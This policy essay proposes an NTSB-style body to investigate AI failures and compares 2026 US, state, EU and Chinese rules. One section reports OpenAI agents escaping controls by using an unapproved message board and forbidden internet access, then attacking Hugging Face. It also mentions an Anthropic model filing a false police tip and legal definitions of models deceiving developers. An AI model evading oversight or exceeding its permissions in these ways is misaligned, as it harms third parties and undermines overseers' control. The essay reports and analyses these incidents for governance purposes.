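The best known of these bodies is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 and took it out of the Transportation Department in 1975, because investigators often need to criticise that department and its aviation regulator, the FAA. The board can't write rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft, so it has no such decisions to defend.

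Investigators usually reach a major crash within hours. They take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, copy records and interview staff. The board can issue subpoenas if anyone refuses to cooperate. If the attorney general decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead.

The board then asks organisations that know the aircraft, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend it engineers. These organisations, called parties, may not send lawyers or insurers, or publicise what they learn during the investigation. Parties help establish the facts and can submit their own views of the cause, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause, usually in public for a major crash. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal car crash because the company had published its own claims about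 what happened, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to evidence for a similar reason.

Investigators release basic facts long before they reach a conclusion. An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington on 29 January 2025. By 11 March, the National Transportation Safety Board had counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport. The board urgently recommended closing one helicopter route while planes were using certain runways. It did not vote on the cause until January 2026.

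American law keeps the board's report, including its finding on the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fight over the board's conclusions. Victims can still use the facts that investigators collected.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can improve safety only by making recommendations. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the replies and judges whether they are acceptable. It has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and says that recipients have acted on about 80% of them.

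### Strengths and weaknesses of the model

Senator Maria Cantwell called the NTSB "the Nation's safety watchdog" when she opened the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-696*. There seems to be no research on which of its features earn this kind of praise. Its separation from the FAA is probably the most important, because the board can call an FAA approval a mistake without admitting one of its own. Releasing facts early also leaves less room for rumour, though some people will never accept the official account. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, investigators took four years to conclude that fuel vapour had probably ignited in a tank, and some people still believe a missile hit the aircraft.

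The party system is the most disputed feature. In a 1999 review commissioned by the board, the research organisation RAND warned of a conflict of interest, because companies that help to establish the facts may also be defending lawsuits over the same crash. RAND recommended using more outside experts. Investigators also depend on companies to keep records. In March 2024, two months after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the board's chair told senators that Boeing still hadn't produced any record of its work on that panel; Boeing believed that none existed.

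The NTSB can't make anyone follow its advice. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that, 18 months after the Washington collision, the board was still urging Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate bills. Its independence isn't guaranteed either. President Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025, although the law lets a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

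Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such systems can be used both to study single cases and to look for patterns across many.

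### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The nearest AI equivalent to a crash investigation followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The harm occurred during internal tests, not after a model had passed pre-release testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

OpenAI missed several warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that in late May an internal team saw an AI agent using an unapproved message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June another team found related activity after an automatic alert. An outage led to a security investigation on 5 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) recount in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*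 that OpenAI paused some evaluations and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

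OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence, which counts in its favour. The missed warnings look like a competence failure, but outsiders can't be sure because the independent investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled those warnings.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI brought in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' activity and more than a million message board entries. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

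The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and mostly the last week, so it left out the warning in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack. The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They also agreed not to examine the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also commented on the draft, and the researchers disclosed that they had changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

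Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in their data to technical resets, so the loss need not mean that anyone hid anything. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They acknowledged that they could not rule out deception by the model.

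The extra four days made a large difference. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as saying that the researchers' understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they got much fuller data. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have received a less accurate account from the same respected researchers.

METR had another possible conflict of interest. Its list of publications includes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, so two of its staff were now investigating an incident involving a model it had assessed. This probably mattered little, because only about 5% of the agents ran on that model. But under a testing mandate, an evaluator would have a serious conflict if it investigated the failure of a model it had tested.

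The table compares these terms with the air-accident model.

| Question | US air crash | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation? | The NTSB, under a legal duty | OpenAI, by choice |
| Who chooses the investigators? | The NTSB | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | OpenAI, by agreement with the researchers |
| How do investigators get evidence? | They secure it themselves and can issue subpoenas. | They asked OpenAI for it. |
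| What can the company do? | Lend engineers and submit its view | Supply data, comment on the draft and remove non-public information |
| Can lawyers use the report in a lawsuit? | They can use the facts but not the board's findings. | No special rule applies. |
| Must anyone answer recommendations? | Yes, the transportation secretary | No |
| How long does it take? | Usually one to two years | Six days on site, with a report about five weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility |

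No law required OpenAI to let outside researchers investigate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". The researchers published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which they had not seen. Hugging Face had already published a technical account in late July, so readers could compare OpenAI's account with the victim's.

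Many people still found the terms inadequate. Jackson and Ford objected that the company had chosen the investigators and decided what they could see. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized only OpenAI and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Cotra herself said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

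Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about the restrictions on the outside researchers, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

### Proposals for a standing investigation body

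METR had asked for something more thorough on 28 July, a month before the report came out. It wanted AI companies to track such incidents and independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They would investigate what in a model's training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower report first.

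Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI went further in September, proposing a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, limit the investigation to the incident, and keep some information confidential, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

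In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an AI Risk Board and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Warner's board would develop the evaluations for frontier models, so it should not also investigate their failures.

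President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time. It had no power to demand evidence, but in April 2024 it published a report concluding that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. To avoid these weaknesses, an AI body needs its own statute and budget, permanent staff and the power to issue subpoenas. At $600,000 a person, the figure used earlier for evaluators, 40 staff would cost about $24 million a year.

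Investigators can copy a model and its logs exactly, unlike the wreckage of an aircraft, so the police and the safety investigators can each have a copy. They can also rerun the model thousands of times. But a company can delete logs in seconds, often through an automatic schedule that nobody thought to stop. The law should therefore require developers to keep the logs and an exact copy of the model as soon as they learn of serious harm.

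The US government moved partly in this direction in October, when three agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents break through their operators' controls. The guidance, which also covers near misses, recommends that developers preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting. Hoefer (2026) warns in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report could be as useful to a victim's lawyer as to a safety researcher. The NTSB's rule on lawsuits is a sensible compromise here.

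Slow detection can delay a report as much as reluctance to report can. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part. Investigators should therefore also ask why discovery took so long.

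A permanent investigative body could have little to do between disasters, but investigating near misses would give it regular work. Its staff would probably come from the few companies and evaluators it investigates, so they could stay out of cases involving their recent employers.

### Three explanations for a failure

If criminals use a tested model to do serious harm, the evaluators may have run the tests badly, the tests may have been the wrong ones, or sound tests may have missed the danger by chance. Each explanation calls for a different response.

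| Explanation | What investigators would find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators ran the tests badly | They skipped steps or misread results, or a proper rerun finds the danger easily. | Correct the evaluator's work and recheck its other passes. |
| The tests were the wrong ones | Even many careful reruns miss the danger. | Design new tests and apply them to similar models. |
| The tests were sound and unlucky | Reruns find the danger occasionally, at a rate the original tests could easily miss. | Tell the public, and consider whether more runs are worth the cost. |

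Investigators should first confirm that the released model was the one the evaluators tested. They can then check the test file against the plan the evaluators registered in advance and repeat the tests on a preserved copy of the model.

Suppose a model shows a dangerous behaviour in 1% of runs, and evaluators run the test 50 times, as the plan requires. The chance that they never see the behaviour is 0.99^50, or about 60%. They can therefore miss it without anyone making a mistake during the testing, but investigators should still ask whether the people who chose 50 runs had good reason to think that was enough.

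A single failure is evidence that the whole testing regime is weak, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and a 20% chance that they catch only 40%. After one dangerous model gets through, the probability that the tests catch only 40% rises from 20% to 60%, because tests that weak miss dangerous models six times as often.

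Investigators could learn more by giving the evaluators ten models that another team had secretly made dangerous. Tests that catch 90% of dangerous models would find at least eight about 93% of the time, while tests that catch 40% would do so only about 1% of the time. If the evaluators found eight or more, the probability that the tests are weak would fall from 60% to about 2%. The planted models would have to resemble real dangerous ones, which is hard to guarantee.

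Investigators also know that the model failed, and this can distort their judgement of the testing. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision less favourably when it turned out badly, even though the doctor had the same information in each case. One remedy is to mix the failed model's test file with those of several other models, remove the names, and ask outside experts which evaluations look careless. If they can't pick out the failed model's evaluation, carelessness is a less likely explanation for the failure. This method would work poorly if the experts could recognise the file from news reports.

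### A timeline for the first year

Suppose again that criminals use Model Q to shut down several hospitals. This timeline combines the rules on withdrawal and publication with an independent investigation.

| When | Who acts and speaks | What they release | What happens to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | The regulator restricts Model Q and advises hospitals. The investigation body orders the developer and evaluator to keep all records. | What users should switch off and what they can use instead | Evaluators continue testing other models. |
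| By 72 hours | The head of the investigation body takes over all questions about the cause, and briefs legislators from every party together. | Confirmed facts, the pass statement and a list of what is still unknown | The regulator issues no new pass that relies on the cyberattack tests. |
| By day 14 | A court decides whether the restriction on Model Q can continue. | The court's reasons | Passes resume for other models, with extra cyberattack tests and a three-month expiry. |
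| By day 30 | Investigators report their early findings, and the compensation fund begins paying if the model probably contributed. | The test file, except for dangerous passages, and any urgent recommendations | Evaluators start rechecking released models that passed the same tests. |
| By six months | Investigators hold a public hearing, and victims can put questions through them. | A progress report and the results of the repeated tests | The regulator replaces the temporary tests if the evidence is ready. |
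| By one year | The investigation body votes in public on the causes. | The final report, with any dissent | The regulator has 90 days to answer each recommendation. |

The regulator's first statement could say: "Model Q passed our tests. It appears to have been used in these attacks. We do not know why the tests did not prevent this, and independent investigators will find out." Officials will be tempted to add that the evaluators followed every procedure, but if that proves false, people will start to suspect that officials lied, even if they made an honest mistake.

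Briefing all parties together makes it a little harder for one of them to claim that the others hid something. Such a briefing might have given Health Department doctors more facts to offer in the quarrel over Dengvaxia, though it would not have stopped the quarrel.

The short halt to some passes follows the example of 1955, when US officials stopped all polio vaccination while they inspected each manufacturer. Halting all AI testing would be a mistake, since it would stop evaluators from looking for similar dangers just when the public most needs them to. If two weeks is too short to design good extra tests, the regulator should extend the halt once and explain why.

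A year is also a tight limit for investigators, since investigations of major air crashes often take longer. But after a year the developer may have replaced Model Q several times, and a perfect account of an obsolete model would help few people. Investigators can publish what they know at 12 months and keep working on the rest.

### Overcorrection in the European Union

New rules usually follow a scandal, and they can also do harm. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices was partly a response to the PIP breast implant fraud. It required stronger clinical evidence for many devices, closer monitoring after sale and tougher checks on certifiers. There was a good case for each change, but the EU made them all at roughly the same time. Certifiers had to requalify while manufacturers were seeking new certificates for thousands of existing products, including some that doctors had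 used safely for decades.

In April 2022 about 22,800 certificates under the old rules were still valid, and about 17,100 of those were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new certificates, but certifiers had issued only 1,990. A review commonly took 13 to 18 months. The shortage of certifiers has since eased. There were about 50 in 2025, up from about 20 when the regulation took effect.

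The EU had to postpone its medical device rules repeatedly. It moved the starting date from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. It also delayed parts of a companion law on diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024. Meanwhile, many devices stayed on sale under the old certificates that the reform was supposed to replace.

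Some products disappeared anyway. In industry surveys, about half of manufacturers said they planned to drop devices. Manufacturers had an interest in exaggerating, but children's heart specialists also warned that they were losing equipment that only a few patients needed. It is hard to estimate how many patients the stricter rules have protected, because the EU tightened them gradually and lacks good figures on harm from devices.

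In December 2025, fifteen years after the PIP fraud came to light, the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. The proposal would loosen rules that the EU had not yet fully applied. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and certifiers would instead review devices at intervals based on risk. Many manufacturers would file safety reports less often, and long-established devices and those for rare conditions would get easier routes to approval. The Commission estimated savings of about 3.3 billion euros a year.

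An AI regulator could have the same problem within months. In the earlier example with eight review teams, about 1% of models arrived when every team was busy. If a frightened legislature doubled the length of the 30-day reviews, that share would rise to about 15%. Getting back to 1% would take 13 teams and cost about $30 million more a year. A legislature that lengthens reviews without paying for more evaluators will create a queue, and then pressure for exemptions.

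The regulator should apply new tests first to new models and to the most dangerous existing ones. Before setting a starting date, it should publish how many evaluators can run the tests and how many models need them. If there are too few evaluators, it can decide in advance to postpone testing lower-risk models.

### Scheduled reviews and a duty to explain

A law can set a date for its own review. The EU's device regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by May 2027, which was far too late because the shortage was obvious five years earlier. Warner's bill would require its AI Risk Board to reassess evaluations "periodically" but sets no interval, so a busy or reluctant board could put off the work indefinitely.

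American drug law is better in one respect. The law that lets the FDA charge companies fees expires every five years, so Congress has to renew it, and the agency and industry renegotiate the review deadlines each time. At the 2012 renewal, they agreed to start counting review time two months later for most drugs with new active ingredients, which gave reviewers more time. The drawback of regular renewal is that drug companies take part in the negotiations, and the FDA can't easily walk away because it depends on their fees.

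For AI, a yearly review of the tests and a wider review of the law every three years would be reasonable starting points. Emergency rules adopted after a failure should expire after six months unless the regulator renews them and explains why. The investigation body, researchers and people harmed by AI should be able to submit evidence on the same terms as developers. Reviews take evaluators away from testing, so the yearly review should focus on tests that have missed a problem, found nothing for a long time or caused long delays.

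The regulator should explain its decision whether it changes a rule or keeps it. A useful explanation would include the problem, the evidence, the expected delay and cost, and the result that would make the regulator reconsider. For example, if the regulator adds a test after the attack on the hospitals, it might predict that evaluators will use the test to find at least three dangerous weaknesses a year that the old tests missed. If they find none after two years, the regulator should drop the test or explain why it still expects them to find some.

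Keeping a rule will sometimes be harder to defend than changing it. If investigators conclude that the evaluators were careful but unlucky, and that more testing would cost too much for the small danger it would remove, the regulator may have to tell bereaved families that it will leave the tests as they are. It should tell them in person before publishing the decision, and give them the figures it relied on.

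## How the laws and bills of 2026 compare

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires anyone but the developer to test a frontier model before release. A presidential order and an accord with six companies rely on voluntary cooperation, and three states have passed laws that bind the largest developers. Several bills in Congress would go further, but any not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The European Union and China already have binding rules.

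### The executive order and the accord

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system anyway, because it used export controls against Anthropic's models less than two weeks after the order. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that officials regularly prevent releases based on unspecified criteria.

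In August, senators sent the administration a letter asking it to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Developers currently have no legal duty to submit a model, but they can't be sure that officials will let them release it.

The accord of 29 September contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published dates that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, had agreed with the companies. Stan lists them:

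| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

None of these promises obliges a company to delay a model or publish what its auditor finds.

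### The FRONTIER Act in July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July.

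The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places more duties on bigger developers. The revenue and spending figures below cover three years.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
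| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. The IVO has a harder task, because it must judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether those fixes are enough.

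The July text would regulate how companies manage risk in general, without ensuring that an outsider tests each model before release. The developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the day of release, but the report would only have to state how far an outsider took part in assessing the model. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model, but the release could go ahead in the meantime.

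The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer demanded one.

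These rules would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June, namely reasons, an end date and a test for getting its models back. But they might not have applied, because the bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and the June order cited foreign military intelligence. A president could probably still use export controls on those grounds.

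### How the July text treats a failed evaluator

The July bill would be strict about an IVO's licence but would make the IVO hard to sue. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that suffered only financial losses, for example, could not sue.

If a model that the IVO had verified failed to meet the bill's safety standard, the under secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence. The only exception is if the IVO showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A single disaster would not automatically lead to revocation, because it would not prove that the model's risks outweighed its benefits. But the bill has no exception for an evaluator that ran good tests and was unlucky. A cautious IVO would therefore have a strong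 reason to list every weakness it could think of, which would make it hard for readers to pick out the serious warnings.

The under secretary would review the size thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models using fewer than 10^26 calculations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong identify further gaps in the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could report a danger confidentially but might lose their job for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The July bill has neither and does not mention CAISI.

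### The three bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on IVOs. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

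The **MONITOR Act**, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and IVOs do the evaluations. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

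**The SAFE AI Act.** Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

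The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full testing mandate, because it covers internal use and does not leave the testing to firms that compete for the developer's business. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers could release models without the required tests until September 2028.

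### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also explain how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

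New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, goes further by requiring third-party audits. Such an audit could reveal that a company has ignored its own rules, but a company with weak rules could still pass by following them.

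*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the transparency, audit and incident-reporting provisions of all three state laws.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including trying to make it misbehave, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information,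 run its own tests, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The details are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model, normally before release, but developers do not need the office's approval to release a model. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become common because there are so few qualified evaluators.

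Under the code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

China's system is closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register before launch. The company tests the model or hires someone else to test it, and officials can also test it. These checks deal mainly with banned political content, discrimination and similar harms, so registration is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Separate rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity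 incidents within one to four hours, depending on the operator, whether or not AI was involved.

### Side by side

A dash marks an unconfirmed point. "None" means that the instrument has no such rule.

| Instrument and status | Test before release? | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block | If time runs out | What the public sees | Incident reports | Liability for harm | Who investigates | Review of the rules |
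|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Voluntary | Federal agencies | Government | Nobody, under the order itself | Developer may release | — | — | — | — | — |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None in the dated promises | Auditor hired by the company | Company | Nobody | No date for finishing audits | Roadmap for safety controls | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | None for each model, but regular audits | Private auditors and IVOs | Developer | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Release does not wait | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audits | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | IVOs mostly immune; no new right to sue developers | No independent body | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every two years |
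| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | — | IVOs | — | Government | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | IVOs | — | Government, by refusing approval | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, and before internal use | Government evaluators | — | Commerce secretary | — | — | Yes; deadline — | Developer, for a model's unintended actions against third parties | — | — |
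| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Audits; timing — | Third-party auditors | — | — | — | Safety information | Yes; deadline — | — | — | — |
| California SB 53 (in force) | None by outsiders | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Release does not wait | Safety framework and model reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No new right to sue for harm | No independent body | Yearly, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None by outsiders | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Release does not wait | Safety framework and model reports | 72 hours | No new right to sue for harm | No independent body | — |
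| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Yes | Developer, plus outsiders under the code | Developer | European Commission | Release does not wait for approval | Summaries, where needed | 2 to 15 days under the code | Separate product liability law | AI Office | Code at least every two years, Act from 2028 |
| China's rules (in force) | Yes, for many public services | Developer or its contractor, and officials | Developer, for its own tests | Internet regulator | — | List of registered services | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents | — | Officials | — |

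No instrument in the table clearly provides for an independent investigation of a failure. It is also often unclear what happens when evaluators run out of time. Where it is clear, as under the executive order, the FRONTIER Act's July text and the laws of California, New York and the EU, the release can go ahead.

### One failure under three instruments

Suppose criminals use the imaginary Model Q to shut down several hospitals. Twelve patients die, repairs cost $300 million, and a week later the developer discovers that its model was involved.

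**Under the White House accord,** none of the promises that carry a date requires the developer to tell anyone about the hospital attack. The public would learn of it only when the hospitals, the press or the company chose to speak, much as Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The auditor might study the attack, but would have no guarantee that it could publish anything.

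**Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act,** the developer would probably not have to report the attack either. The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident: someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, the developer loses control of the model, the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way, or a catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. On the most natural reading, the attack's 12 deaths and $300 million of damage fall below these thresholds. California's law uses the same figures.

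If 60 patients had died, the developer would have 72 hours to send the under secretary a confidential report. State attorneys general who had asked for such reports would get it too. If the IVO decided that its last assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that warning. The developer has to publish only the regular assessment, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If the IVO had just finished an assessment, the public might wait seven months for the next one. The under secretary's yearly report to Congress would cover the incident without naming the company.

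An emergency order would disclose some information sooner, because it must describe the danger and Congress receives a copy. But the secretary might see no need for one if the developer had already fixed the problem.

**Under the EU's code,** the 12 deaths would require the developer to report to the AI Office within ten days of learning of its model's role, or within two days if the disruption to the hospitals was serious and irreversible. The Commission could then order the developer to restrict the model. The code sets no deadline for telling the public, so patients' families would depend on the Commission or the developer choosing to tell them.

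The European regulator would therefore be told about smaller disasters than its American counterpart would, but in all three cases the public might hear nothing official for months. An American bill could fix much of this by counting any death to which a model materially contributed and by requiring the regulator to publish a short notice within days of receiving a report.

### Supporters and opponents

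AI companies mostly want a single national law. In its June blueprint, OpenAI called for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent state laws into federal law and stop the states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In September the company again asked for national requirements. It has a fair point about conflicting rules, since a developer could face three deadlines and three definitions if the same incident fell under the laws of California and New York and the EU's code. But a company also gains if the national rule is weaker than the state rules it replaces. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, which its June blueprint does not do.

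Obernolte made a similar case for the July bill, saying in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because licensed IVOs can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into law go out of date. The MONITOR Act poses the greatest risk of delay for companies, because every covered release would have to wait for approval.

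Safety groups think voluntary schemes are inadequate. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The accord, signed two weeks later, met none of these requests.

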